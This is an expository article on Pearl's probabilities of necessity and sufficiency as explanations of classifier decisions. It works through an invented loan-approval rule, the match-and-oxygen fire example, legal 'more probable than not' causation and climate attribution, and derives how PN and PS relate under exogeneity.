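# Probability of sufficiency and probability of necessity as explanations of classifier decisions

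## What it means to explain a classifier's decision

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency measure how far a feature of a case accounts for a classifier's decision about it. A classifier is a function f that takes the features of a case (such as a loan applicant's income, savings and past defaults) and returns one of a fixed set of decisions, here usually yes or no. Lenders use classifiers to score credit and doctors use them in diagnosis, but the function is often too complicated for anyone to tell from inspecting it why it returned a given decision. The probability of necessity is the probability that the decision would have changed without the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature would have produced the decision in a case where both were absent. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined both exactly in *Probabilities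 of causation*, for uses that included epidemiology and law. Since about 2020 researchers have adapted them to machine-learning models in several conflicting ways.

People who want an explanation usually have some other outcome in mind. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score is exactly what it is than about why it falls below some threshold, say 700. With a yes-or-no classifier, the outcome a rejected applicant has in mind is clearly a yes.

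A local explanation concerns a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of one applicant. A global explanation describes which features affect the model's output across all the cases it handles, and by how much. A feature can have a large effect across the whole population but none on a particular applicant's decision. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, built a system that produces both kinds of explanation for a loan classifier based on German credit data. It also produces what they call contextual explanations, which concern a group of applicants who share some attribute. In their example, a better account status was more likely to overturn a refusal for men than for women.

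### The loan rule

A small invented classifier makes these ideas easier to check by hand. A bank approves an applicant who has a guarantor (A), or who has both no recent default (B) and a high income (C). The three features are independent: 20% of applicants have a guarantor, 90% have no recent default, and 50% have a high income. The bank therefore approves 56 out of every 100 applicants and refuses 44. The last column of the table gives the decision the same rule would return if the applicant's income were high and the other two features stayed the same.

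| Applicants per 100 | Guarantor (A) | No recent default (B) | High income (C) | Decision | Decision with high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | either | either | approve | approve |
| 36 | no | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| 36 | no | yes | no | refuse | approve |
| 4 | no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The reason for a refusal can be hard to pin down even when the decision rule is simple. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused her. Had her score been good, the bank would also have refused her. Neither change alone alters the outcome, yet her credit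 score played no part in the decision, because the bank never checked it. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among the features, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between gender and credit. Urbaniak and colleagues object that such tools treat predictive importance as causal responsibility.

The loan rule produces a milder version of Alice's case. The applicants in the bottom row have a recent default, a low income and no guarantor. Neither a clean record nor a high income alone would have got them the loan, but both together would have. How we explain their rejections depends on which features we allow to vary and which we hold fixed, and when people talk about reasons, they usually leave this unspecified.

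### Conditions in logic, and causes

The traditional vocabulary for such matters is that of necessary and sufficient conditions. In logic, x is a sufficient condition for y when "if x, then y" is true, so that x never occurs without y. And x is a necessary condition for y when "if y, then x" is true, so that y never occurs without x. Under the loan rule a guarantor is sufficient for approval. It isn't necessary, since 36 applicants in 100 get their loan without one. A clean record and a high income are jointly sufficient, but neither is sufficient alone, and no single feature is necessary for approval at all. (This is a common situation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that features which set one class of decisions apart from the others do not always exist.)

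High income is what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. High income and a clean record together are sufficient for a loan, but neither is enough without the other, and there are other ways to qualify. A clean record is therefore an INUS condition too. The classification treats the two alike, even though nine applicants in ten have a clean record and only half have a high income. It doesn't reflect that applicants who lack only the income are common, while those who lack only the clean record are rare. Assigning probabilities to necessity and sufficiency is one way to recover that difference.

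Logic has a second, more serious shortcoming for this purpose. "x is sufficient for y" and "y is necessary for x" are the same claim, since both rule out only x without y. So if a guarantor is sufficient for approval, approval is necessary for having a guarantor. We can use this to infer that an applicant the bank refused has no guarantor. But as a causal claim it is backwards, because the bank's decision does not affect whether she has one.

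The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) uses the sentence "If you touch me, I'll scream" to illustrate a problem with the textbook equivalence between the two kinds of condition. By that equivalence, my screaming is a necessary condition of your touching me, which nobody would naturally say. The entry distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. For example, using my key is a reason why the door opened, while the open door is a reason for thinking that I used my key. Either fact can be inferred from the other, but explanations normally run in only one direction. Watson and colleagues make the same distinction for causes, noting that if x is a necessary cause of y, it does not follow that y is a sufficient cause of x.

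The philosopher Gilberto Gomes has argued that the equivalence still holds if, when x is a sufficient cause of y, we call y a necessary *effect* of x. This wording preserves the logic, but it concedes that causes and effects must be distinguished. That distinction matters to a refused applicant, who wants to know what led to the decision rather than what the decision is evidence of.

Pearl attributes the difficulty to notation. Logical formulas and ordinary conditional probabilities cannot distinguish a stable mechanism from a relationship that merely happens to hold. For example, "if she has a guarantor, the bank approves" and "if the bank refuses, she has no guarantor" are both true of the loan rule, but only the first describes how the bank decides.

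### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model supplies the missing direction. It has a set of background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; a set of variables V inside the model; and, for each variable in V, a function that fixes its value from the others and from the background. For the loan rule:

- A = U_A, B = U_B and C = U_C, where the U's stand for whatever in an applicant's life settles whether she has a guarantor, a clean record and a high income;
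- Y = f(A, B, C), which is 1 (approve) if A = 1 or if B = C = 1, and otherwise 0 (refuse).

Each equation assigns the value of its right side to the variable on its left. The features determine the decision, so changing the decision does not change whether there is a guarantor. A probability distribution over the U's (here independent, with probabilities of 20%, 90% and 50%) then determines the probabilities of all the other variables.

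An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. In the model, one replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The intervention can affect variables that depend on the one set, but not that variable's usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Intervening on the flame could mean setting it to low regardless of the gas level, perhaps with kerosene and a match. The meat then comes out rare, and the knob's position does not change.

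Pearl distinguishes setting a variable (doing) from observing it (seeing). In his example, someone who finds a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who switches the sprinkler on can't infer either from its running, because the season no longer affects whether it runs.

A counterfactual is a statement of what the outcome would have been under an intervention, given what we observed. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines its value, Y_x(u), as the solution for Y in the altered model, with the background held at u. If we fully know an applicant's background, the result is not random, and the rule returns a yes or a no. Usually we know only part of u. Computing the probability of a counterfactual then takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

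Suppose a woman applied under the loan rule, and we know only that the bank refused her. Would a high income have got her the loan?

1. **Infer the background conditions.** The refusal shows that she has no guarantor and that she does not have both a clean record and a high income. That leaves the 44 refused applicants in the table, of whom 36 have a clean record. The probability that she has one therefore drops from 0.90 to 36/44, or about 0.82. The refusal is itself some evidence of a default.
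2. **Change the variable.** Delete the equation C = U_C and write C = 1. Her guarantor (none) and her record (probably clean) stay as the first step left them.
3. **Recompute the outcome.** With no guarantor and a high income, she gets the loan exactly when her record is clean. The answer is 36/44, about 0.82.

We have to draw inferences from the refusal before changing her income in the model, because she was refused at her actual income. If we first raised every applicant's income and then looked only at those the altered model refuses, we would find only people with a default and no guarantor, and would wrongly conclude that a high income never helps anyone.

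More information about the woman would change the probability. It is 0 if her file shows a recent default and 1 if her record is clean. Conditioning on a low income as well as on the refusal gives what Pearl calls the probability of sufficiency.

### Everyone, or only those whom the bank refused

The 0.82 is the share of refused applicants who would be approved if they had a high income. It is easy to confuse with the overall approval rate if every applicant had a high income. The bank would then approve everyone with a guarantor and, among the rest, everyone with a clean record, for a rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Of those 92 approvals per 100 applicants, 56 had already been made. The other 36 come from the 44 applicants who were refused, and 36/44 ≈ 0.82.

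Galhotra and colleagues draw the same distinction for repayment periods. Given past data and a diagram of which variables influence which, one can estimate how many loans the bank would approve if all applicants chose 24 months. But how many of the *denied* applicants would have been approved with 24 months is a counterfactual question about people selected by their actual outcome, and it cannot be expressed in terms of interventions on the whole population.

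The two answers differ by ten percentage points for the loan rule, but they can differ by much more. In an example from *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019), a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and a single fair coin decides whether both are present or both absent. If an experimenter intervenes to strike a match, fire follows half the time. But on any occasion when there was no fire, the oxygen was missing too, so striking a match would not have started one, and the counterfactual probability is zero. If two separate coins decided whether the oxygen and the struck match were present, the experiment would still produce fire half the time, but on some of the occasions without a fire, a match would have started one. The experiment alone therefore can't distinguish the two set-ups.

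Pearl observes that no experiment directly measures what fraction of the patients who recovered under a treatment would have failed to recover without it, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a classifier, anyone who has access can resubmit an applicant's file with only the income field changed, and the result is the classifier's true output for the altered input. For this reason, the system that Galhotra and colleagues built needs only a record of the algorithm's inputs and outputs, not access to its internals.

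However, rerunning the model only evaluates the equation for Y. The equations for the features describe the world outside the classifier. A real person whose income rises may also save more and miss fewer payments, so changing only the income in a file may describe an applicant who is very unlikely to exist. This problem doesn't arise in the loan example because its features are independent by stipulation. Explaining a decision about a real applicant requires finding out, or assuming, how a change in one feature would affect the others.

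## The two probabilities and the question each answers

The 0.82 chance that a high income would have got a refused applicant the loan is an average over all 44 refusals. Four of those applicants already have a high income, so asking what a high income would do for them makes little sense. Pearl's probability of sufficiency leaves them out, which raises the figure to 36/40, or 0.90. His definitions all compare the decision with a feature to the decision without it, and they differ mainly in which cases are in the denominator.

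### The definitions

Let a feature X be present (x) or absent (x'), and let a decision Y be the one we want to explain (y) or some other (y'). Write y_x for "the decision would be y if we set the feature to x", and y'_{x'} for "the decision would not be y if we set the feature to x'". The definitions from 1999 are then:

- PN = P(y'_{x'} | x, y), the probability of necessity. Among cases with both the feature and the decision, it is the probability that removing the feature would change the decision.
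- PS = P(y_x | x', y'), the probability of sufficiency. Among cases with neither, it is the probability that adding the feature would produce the decision.
- PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'}), the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Among all cases, it is the probability that the decision would be y with the feature and not y without it.

Here the feature is high income and the decision is loan approval. In every 100 applicants, 46 have a high income and a loan. Ten of these have a guarantor and would have got the loan with a low income too. The other 36 would not, so PN is 36/46, or about 0.78. Another 40 applicants have a low income and no loan. Of these, 36 have a clean record and would have got the loan with a high income, so PS is 36/40, or 0.90. PNS covers all 100 applicants. The decision depends on income for the 72 who have a clean record and no guarantor, so PNS is 0.72.

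Those 72 are the 36 from the first count plus the 36 from the second. This is no accident. If someone's decision would follow her income in both directions, then at the moment she has either a high income and a loan or neither. Pearl proves the general relation:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x', y') · PS

None of the three is enough to fix the other two, however.

Pearl conditions PS on both x and y being absent because PS is meant to measure the capacity of x to *produce* y, and producing something means bringing it about where it wasn't there before. PS is high when the feature reliably sets off a process that leads to the outcome, whereas PN is high when nothing else would have maintained the outcome without the feature.

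He also defines two related probabilities that condition only on the outcome, not on the feature. The probability of enablement, P(y_x | y'), covers everyone without the outcome. The 0.82 for refused applicants is a probability of enablement. The probability of disablement, P(y'_{x'} | y), covers everyone with the outcome, and for high income it is 36/56, or 0.64.

Usage of these terms varies. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), for instance, calls Pearl's terminology confusing and reserves "sufficiency" for the plain conditional probability P(y | x).

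### The match and the oxygen

Pearl's favourite illustration is again the fire that needs both oxygen and a struck match. Suppose this time that 99% of rooms contain oxygen, that someone strikes a match in 1% of rooms, and that the two are independent. Then 10,000 rooms divide up like this:

| Rooms | Oxygen | Match struck | Fire | If someone struck a match | If the room had oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
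| 99 | yes | yes | yes | fire | fire |
| 9,801 | yes | no | no | fire | no fire |
| 1 | no | yes | no | no fire | fire |
| 99 | no | no | no | no fire | no fire |

Only the 99 rooms in the top row have a fire. None of those fires would have happened without the match or without the oxygen, so PN is 1 for both.

To find PS for the match, we look at the 9,900 rooms with no struck match and no fire. A match would start a fire in the 9,801 of them that have oxygen, so PS is 0.99. To find PS for the oxygen, we look at the 100 rooms with no oxygen and no fire. Supplying oxygen would start a fire only in the one room with a struck match, so PS is 0.01. When an outcome needs two independent causes, the PS of each equals the probability of the other.

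Conditioning on the wrong group is an easy mistake. In 2019 Pearl defined PS correctly, but his derivation conditions only on there being no fire, which gives the probability of enablement. This barely changes the result for the match (9,801/9,901, still about 0.99), but for the oxygen it gives 1/9,901, about a hundredth of the correct 0.01. In the version with two separate coins, he gets 1/3 for each cause, but his definition gives 1/2, because half of the rooms without a match have oxygen. When oxygen is common and matches are rare, the match scores higher with either group, so his conclusion still holds.

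### Why Pearl wants both

We find the match a better explanation of the fire than the oxygen, and Pearl concludes that this must be due to sufficiency alone. The fire depended equally on the match and the oxygen, since PN is 1 for both. If anything, Pearl remarks, PN is higher for the oxygen, because a stray spark could have replaced the match but nothing could have replaced the oxygen.

Sufficiency isn't enough on its own either. Suppose someone shoots at a man from 1,000 metres away and kills him. Shots from that distance hardly ever hit, so PS is low, and an explanation based only on general tendencies would leave out the shooting, even though this shot did hit and the man would otherwise be alive.

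PN can also miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same outcome. In another of Pearl's examples, two perfect marksmen fire at a prisoner on their captain's signal. If either had held his fire, the other would still have killed the prisoner, so PN is 0 for each shot. PS is 1 for each, because if the court had spared the prisoner, either shot alone would have killed him. Pearl infers that a robot explaining why a fire broke out "has no choice but to consider both PN and PS", but he gives no rule for combining them.

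Even together, PN and PS can't always show what produced an output. Pearl describes a light that comes on when either of two switches is on. Inside the circuit, turning on switch 1 also disconnects switch 2, so when both are on, only switch 1 lights the bulb. PN and PS can't show this because they depend only on how the output responds to the inputs. They also couldn't show that the imaginary bank refused Alice without looking at her credit score, because a bank that checked everyone's score and gender, and approved only men with good credit, would make exactly the same decisions.

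### Sufficiency or rarity?

The argument about the match rules out PN as the reason people cite the match rather than the oxygen, but it doesn't establish that PS is the reason. The obvious alternative is that people may cite whatever was unusual, since struck matches are unusual and oxygen isn't.

The PS of the match depends only on how common oxygen is, so it would still be 0.99 if someone struck a match in half of all rooms. But when an outcome needs two independent causes, the rarer one always has the higher PS, because the other cause is more common. Ranking the causes by PS gives the same order as ranking them by rarity, so the example Pearl relies on can't be used to distinguish the two accounts.

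Suppose an explosion needs both a struck match (one house in 100) and a gas leak (one house in 1,000). The leak has the higher PS, as it should, but its PS is only 0.01. Oxygen had the same PS in the fire example, yet a gas leak explains an explosion far better than oxygen explains a fire. So although PS can rank the causes of one event sensibly, its size is a poor guide to how good an explanation is.

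Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's dropped match would be enough to start. PS is 1 for both causes, however rare either is, which suggests that PS doesn't just measure rarity. PN is higher for the more common cause. If lightning strikes on 10% of occasions and the arsonist drops a match on 1%, independently, PN is 0.99 for the lightning and 0.90 for the match.

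Human judgment seems to reverse in the same way. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes a pattern in which people cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both causes, and the normal one when either would be enough. If "normal" means "common", PS picks the cause people cite in the first case, where PN ties, and PN picks it in the second, where PS ties. This pattern supports using both probabilities more strongly than the match and oxygen example does on its own.

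However, "normal" can mean what ought to happen as well as what is common, an ambiguity that *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) warns about. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is away and her neighbour doesn't water them. Either different weather or watering would have saved the flowers. Some philosophers call the weather a cause but not the neighbour's inaction. PS can match this judgement because the PS of the weather equals the probability that nobody waters the flowers, which is high since neighbours seldom water other people's flowers.

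But the neighbour could instead be a gardener whom the homeowner pays to come. If dry spells make up 30% of the time and the gardener skips one visit in ten, PS is 0.3 for his absence and 0.1 for the weather. If he skips nine in ten, PS is still 0.3 for his absence but rises to 0.9 for the weather. Judged by PS, the weather becomes a better explanation of the dead flowers as he skips more visits, whereas most of us would blame him more. PS can't reflect that judgment because it depends only on frequencies, not on the gardener's duty to come. Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank possible situations by how normal they are, and leave open what makes a situation normal.

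Their approach and Pearl's both have the difficulty that someone must choose the background. Halpern and Hitchcock note that in a chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we would blame the oxygen for a fire. PS also reverses if we compute it for such chambers instead of ordinary rooms. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) concedes that a modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ordering of normality. For PS, the corresponding choice is the population. The PS of a high income under the loan rule is 0.90 among all applicants, 1 among those with a clean record, and 0 among those with a recent default.

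PS differs between the match and the oxygen in a fire only because oxygen is common and lit matches are not. The two are symmetric in the equation for the fire, so the difference in PS doesn't mark a physical difference between causes and background conditions. Pearl points out that to a chemist the usual roles are reversed, because fire is a process of oxidation, so oxygen is the active agent and the match merely raises the temperature.

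### More probable than not

PN has a longer history outside explanation research, mostly in disputes over who should pay for an injury. Pearl opens the 1999 paper with the standard courts commonly apply in such cases: the plaintiff should win only if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage. Lawyers usually take "caused" to mean that the damage would not have happened without the action. On that reading, the plaintiff must show that PN is above 0.5. Conditioning on both the exposure and the injury makes sense because both have normally happened by the time of a lawsuit. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland were already calling this quantity the "probability of causation" in 1989.

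Courts often estimate the probability of necessity (PN) from the relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. Suppose the disease affects two in 1,000 exposed people and one in 1,000 others. If the groups are otherwise alike and the exposure never protects anyone, one of every two exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, so PN is 0.5. A relative risk above 2 therefore puts PN above one half. Jin Tian and Pearl (2000) call this rule conservative. If the exposure does protect some people, it must have harmed more people than the difference in rates suggests, so PN may be higher than this estimate.

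Pearl applies the formula to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. The relative risk is 1.6 and PN is about 0.375, so on these figures alone, the family of a child who died after high exposure would not meet the legal standard. PS is about 0.00016, so roughly one in 6,000 of the surviving children with low exposure would have died had their exposure been high. A bereaved family would need PN from these data, while an official deciding whether to allow more tests would need PS.

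However, a relative risk below 2 doesn't refute a claim. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, stresses that the formula gives only a lower bound, so the true probability may still be above one half.

Lawyers also make a distinction similar to the one between PS and PN. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for US judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) separate general causation (can this substance cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it cause this plaintiff's disease?). General causation, like PS, concerns capacity, though a very small PS would be enough to establish it. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* likewise makes evidence of capacity the first stage, without which experts shouldn't try to attribute an individual's illness.

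Scholars disagree about whether a probability from group data can settle an individual case. Green and colleagues consider that step beyond the limits of epidemiology, though they acknowledge a large body of court precedent for taking it. The legal scholar R. W. Wright argues that a statistical probability alone, however high, isn't enough unless the court comes to believe the fact in question. This is less of a problem with a classifier, because one can rerun it on the applicant's own file.

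Pearl thinks the law should consider sufficiency as well as necessity, but leaves open how much weight to give each. Someone who strikes a match ought to expect oxygen in the room, whereas someone who fails to remove the oxygen needn't expect anybody to strike a match. This argument is about what people should foresee, and so about blame, which means it doesn't easily apply to an applicant's income.

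### A single applicant

Suppose a woman with a high income gets the loan, and we want to explain the approval by her income. PN concerns applicants like her, who have both the income and the loan. PS doesn't cover her, because it concerns applicants who have neither. Pearl accepts the consequence that sufficiency cannot explain an event that has happened, though he admits it sounds strange. To test for sufficiency, he says, we have to imagine a world in which x and y are both absent, add x, and see whether y follows.

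PS describes the situation of someone deciding whether to make a change. Tian and Pearl imagine a Mr. B, who has survived a disease without taking a certain painkiller and wonders how dangerous it would be to start. In their invented data, two in 1,000 of the patients who chose the drug died, as did 16 in 1,000 of those who took it in a randomized trial. Neither figure is Mr. B's risk, because he is one of the people who went without the drug and survived. His risk is PS. Based on the data, PS is between 0.2% and 3.1%. A low-income applicant who was refused a loan and wonders whether a better-paid job would get her approved is in the same position.

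The probability that a high income would have got her the loan, given her low income and her refusal, is 0.90. This is the PS of a high income for approval and, by definition, also the PN of a low income for refusal, so which name we use depends on how we phrase the question. If she asks instead whether her low income was *sufficient* for the refusal, the answer comes from approved applicants with high incomes, 78% of whom would lose the loan if their income were low. Because that figure describes other people's loans, it explains very little about her own refusal.

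The natural remedy seems to be to add what we know about the individual. With PN, we just add the new facts to the condition. With PS, doing so can give the wrong answer, as an example from Pearl shows. A single rifleman hits his target 99% of the time, and the prisoner he shoots at might also die of fright. The prisoner dies, and the bullet turns up in his leg, so this shot wasn't sufficient to kill him. But if we add "bullet in the leg" to the condition of PS, we get the probability that a living prisoner with a bullet already in his leg would die if the rifleman shot him. Pearl instead conditions on what we *would* find after the shot, replacing PS with P(y_x | e_x, x', y'), where e is the evidence. This probability is 0, because the shot would kill none of the prisoners it would hit in the leg.

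This works for evidence that the cause itself brings about, but not for facts that were already true. Suppose the approved woman has a guarantor as well as a high income. The bank never refuses anyone with a guarantor, so no refused low-income applicant has one. PS is then undefined, because the group it would be calculated from is empty.

When we know all of the applicant's features, and changing one wouldn't affect the others, PS adds nothing to PN. We lower her income and leave the rest of her file unchanged. If the bank would then refuse her, her income was necessary, and PS is 1 because restoring the income restores the approval she actually got. If the bank would still approve her, PS is undefined. PS can differ from PN only if we let some of her other features vary, and then it describes how a high income works for a range of applicants. Tian and Pearl similarly say that necessity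 concerns a specific event, while sufficiency concerns the general tendency of one type of event to produce another.

Philosophers have also tried to define sufficiency for events that did happen. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, revisits an idea close to Mackie's INUS condition. He combines six precise definitions of "sufficient" with two interpretations of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of a cause.

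## How far apart the two probabilities can be

PN and PS are fairly close under the loan rule, where a high income has a PN of 0.78 and a PS of 0.90, but in the Utah leukaemia data PN is about 2,300 times as large as PS. When a feature is exogenous, meaning that its value is independent of everything else that determines the decision, the ratio between the two probabilities depends only on how often the decision is y among cases with the feature and how often it is y among cases without it.

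### The gap formula

The derivation for PN has four steps.

1. By the definition of conditional probability, PN is P(x, y, y'_{x'}) divided by P(x, y).
2. Setting a feature to the value someone already has leaves her decision as it was. So for people with the feature, we can replace y (the decision they got) with y_x (the decision they would get with the feature). The numerator becomes P(x, y_x, y'_{x'}).
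3. Under exogeneity, whether someone has the feature is independent of how her decision would respond to it. The numerator is therefore P(x) · P(y_x, y'_{x'}), or P(x) · PNS.
4. The denominator, P(x, y), equals P(x) · P(y | x), so P(x) cancels.

The result is

PN = PNS / P(y | x)

and the same steps for the cases with neither the feature nor the decision give

PS = PNS / P(y' | x').

Tian and Pearl note that step 3 needs a strong form of exogeneity, in which the feature is independent of the two potential decisions taken together. Independence from each separately is enough only if the decision is also monotonic, meaning adding the feature never turns a y into a not-y. The loan rule meets both conditions.

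Dividing one formula by the other removes PNS:

PN / PS = P(y' | x') / P(y | x)

So if PNS is above zero, PN is larger than PS exactly when P(y' | x') is larger than P(y | x). Since P(y' | x') is 1 − P(y | x'), this is the same as

P(y | x) + P(y | x') < 1.

If the two rates add up to more than 1, PS is larger. If they add up to 1, PN and PS are equal, though they could both be high or both be low. In an example from Pearl, we bet on a fair coin and win a dollar if we guess correctly. We win half the time whether we bet on heads or tails, so the rates add up to 1. Here PN and PS are both 1, because every winner would have lost with the other bet and every loser would have won. If the bookie instead ignored our bet and paid out whenever the coin landed heads, the rates would not change, but PN and PS would both be 0.

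Monotonicity rules out this ambiguity. If the feature never costs anyone a y, then everyone who would get y without it would also get y with it. The extra cases of y that come with the feature are exactly the ones that depend on it, so PNS = P(y | x) − P(y | x'). The two rates then determine all three probabilities. In each row of this table, the feature makes the difference for one case in 100:

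| Rate of y with the feature | Rate of y without it | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

### Rare outcomes and common ones

The probability of necessity (PN) tends to be higher for rare outcomes, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) for common ones. When an outcome y is rare, few cases with the feature get y, so the ones that got it because of the feature can easily be a large share of them, which makes PN high. PS is low because most cases without the feature don't get y, and adding the feature would change only a small share of them. When y is common, few cases have neither the feature nor y, so the ones that would get y if the feature were added can easily be a large share of them, which makes PS high.

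Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PS and PN each also have an upper bound. PS can't exceed P(y | x), because it leaves out the cases that would get y anyway and so covers only cases that are less likely to get y. Likewise, PN can't exceed P(y' | x'). If a fraud detector flags 2% of payments made with foreign cards and no other payments, the PN of a foreign card is 1, because the detector would have flagged none of those payments had the card been domestic. The card's PS is only 0.02.

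Climate scientists face the same problem when they ask whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a heatwave. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) used earlier climate simulations to reanalyse the European summer of 2003 in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*. They took the yearly chance of a summer that hot to be 1 in 125 with the emissions and 1 in 1,250 without them. These figures give a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072, so the emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave but almost certainly not sufficient.

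The two yearly chances are arbitrary choices from wide ranges. The simulations give an average interval between such summers of 100 to 1,000 years with the emissions and 350 to 2,500 years without them. Depending on the choice, PN could be anywhere from zero to 0.96. PS can't be above 0.01, because even with the emissions the yearly chance is at most 1 in 100. The low PS is therefore much more certain than the high PN, but it follows almost entirely from the rarity of such summers.

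Hannart and colleagues then changed the outcome to at least one such summer in 200 years. The chances rise to about 0.80 with the emissions and 0.15 without them. Because these add up to nearly 1, PN and PS are nearly equal, at about 0.8 each. The simulated climate is the same in both calculations, and PS rises from under 1% to about 80% because the new outcome is much more likely. The 200-year calculation assumes that the yearly chances stayed constant for two centuries, which they concede is unrealistic. They expect a more realistic calculation to lower PN slightly and PS possibly a lot.

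A lender makes a similar choice when it sets the credit score cut-off for approving a loan. With a very high cut-off, approvals are rare and the features that help people get them tend to have a higher PN than PS. With a very low cut-off, the same features tend to have a higher PS than PN.

### The loan rule, feature by feature

The three features of the loan rule are independent and none of them counts against an applicant, so we can calculate both probabilities from approval rates.

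- **Guarantor.** The bank approves everyone who has one, a rate of 1. Without one, an applicant needs both a clean record and a high income, so the rate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. PNS is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, PN is 0.55/1 = 0.55, and PS is 0.55/0.55 = 1.
- **No recent default.** An applicant with a clean record also needs a guarantor or a high income, so the rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. After a default only a guarantor helps, and the rate is 0.2. PNS is 0.4, PN is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, and PS is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.
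- **High income.** The rate is 0.92 with a high income and 0.2 without, so PNS is 0.72. Dividing by 0.92 and by 0.8 gives the same PN (0.78) and PS (0.90) as counting applicants did.

| Feature | Sum of the two rates | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor (A) | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| No recent default (B) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High income (C) | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

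Each measure ranks the features differently. PN ranks income first, then record, then guarantor. PS ranks guarantor first, then income, then record, and PNS ranks income first, then guarantor, then record.

The guarantor ranks last by PN and first by PS. Of the applicants who have one, 45% would have got the loan without it, but adding a guarantor to a refused application always reverses the refusal. *Causality-Based Feature Importance Quantifying Methods* (2023) defines three separate feature importance scores from PN, PS and PNS, and describes PN as the probability that "x is the reason for y". By that description, a guarantor would be the least likely of the three features to be the reason for an approval, though it is the only one that can secure a loan by itself.

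Whether approval is rare or common overall doesn't always determine which of PN and PS is higher. The bank approves 56% of all applicants, yet the PN of a clean record is higher than its PS. The overall approval rate mostly reflects applicants with clean records, who make up 90% of the total, whereas the sign condition gives equal weight to the approval rates with and without the feature. For income, the overall rate and the sign condition agree because exactly half of the applicants have a high income. If only one in ten did, the bank would approve 27% of applicants, but income would still have a PN of 0.78 and a PS of 0.90, because under exogeneity how common a feature is doesn't affect its own PN or PS.

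### What PNS adds up

The identity PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x', y') · PS helps to explain the third ranking. It holds for any feature with two values, with or without exogeneity. Out of every 100 applicants:

- 20 have a guarantor and a loan, and 55% of them (11) needed the guarantor. Another 44 have neither, and a guarantor would help all of them. The total is 55.
- 54 have a clean record and a loan, and two thirds of them (36) needed the clean record. Another 8 have neither, and a clean record would help half of them (4). The total is 40.

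The PNS of a guarantor comes mostly from refused applicants, and the PNS of a clean record comes almost entirely from approved ones. The clean record has a higher PN than the guarantor but a lower PNS, because 44 of the bank's refused applicants lack a guarantor and only 8 have a recent default.

Under exogeneity, PNS is never larger than the probability of necessity or the probability of sufficiency, because each equals PNS divided by a number no greater than 1. It therefore can't lie strictly between them, although Galhotra and colleagues describe it as a balance between necessity and sufficiency. The weights in the identity usually add up to less than 1 because they leave out people who have the feature without the decision, or the decision without the feature.

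For features with more than two values, Galhotra and colleagues show that the identity becomes an inequality, in which PNS can exceed the weighted sum by up to the share of cases with neither of the two values compared. Suppose that 50 of our 100 applicants have a high income, 30 a middle income and 20 a low one, and that the bank treats middle incomes like low ones. For 72 of them, a high income would still lead to a loan and a low income to a refusal. PN covers the 36 of these who have a high income and a loan, and PS covers the roughly 14 who have a low income and no loan. The remaining 22 or so have a middle income, so neither PN nor PS covers them.

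This matters in practice because few real features have only two values. Galhotra and colleagues sort continuous features into bins and report the highest score across all pairs of values. The necessity and sufficiency they report for a feature may therefore come from different pairs, and then neither the identity nor the gap formula applies to them.

### "And" rules and "or" rules

Suppose a decision y requires both x and an independent condition that holds with probability q, as a fire requires both a match and oxygen. Then PN is 1 and PS is q. Now suppose that either x or an independent alternative, available with probability r, is enough for y. The probability of y is 1 with x and r without it, so PS is 1 and PN is 1 − r.

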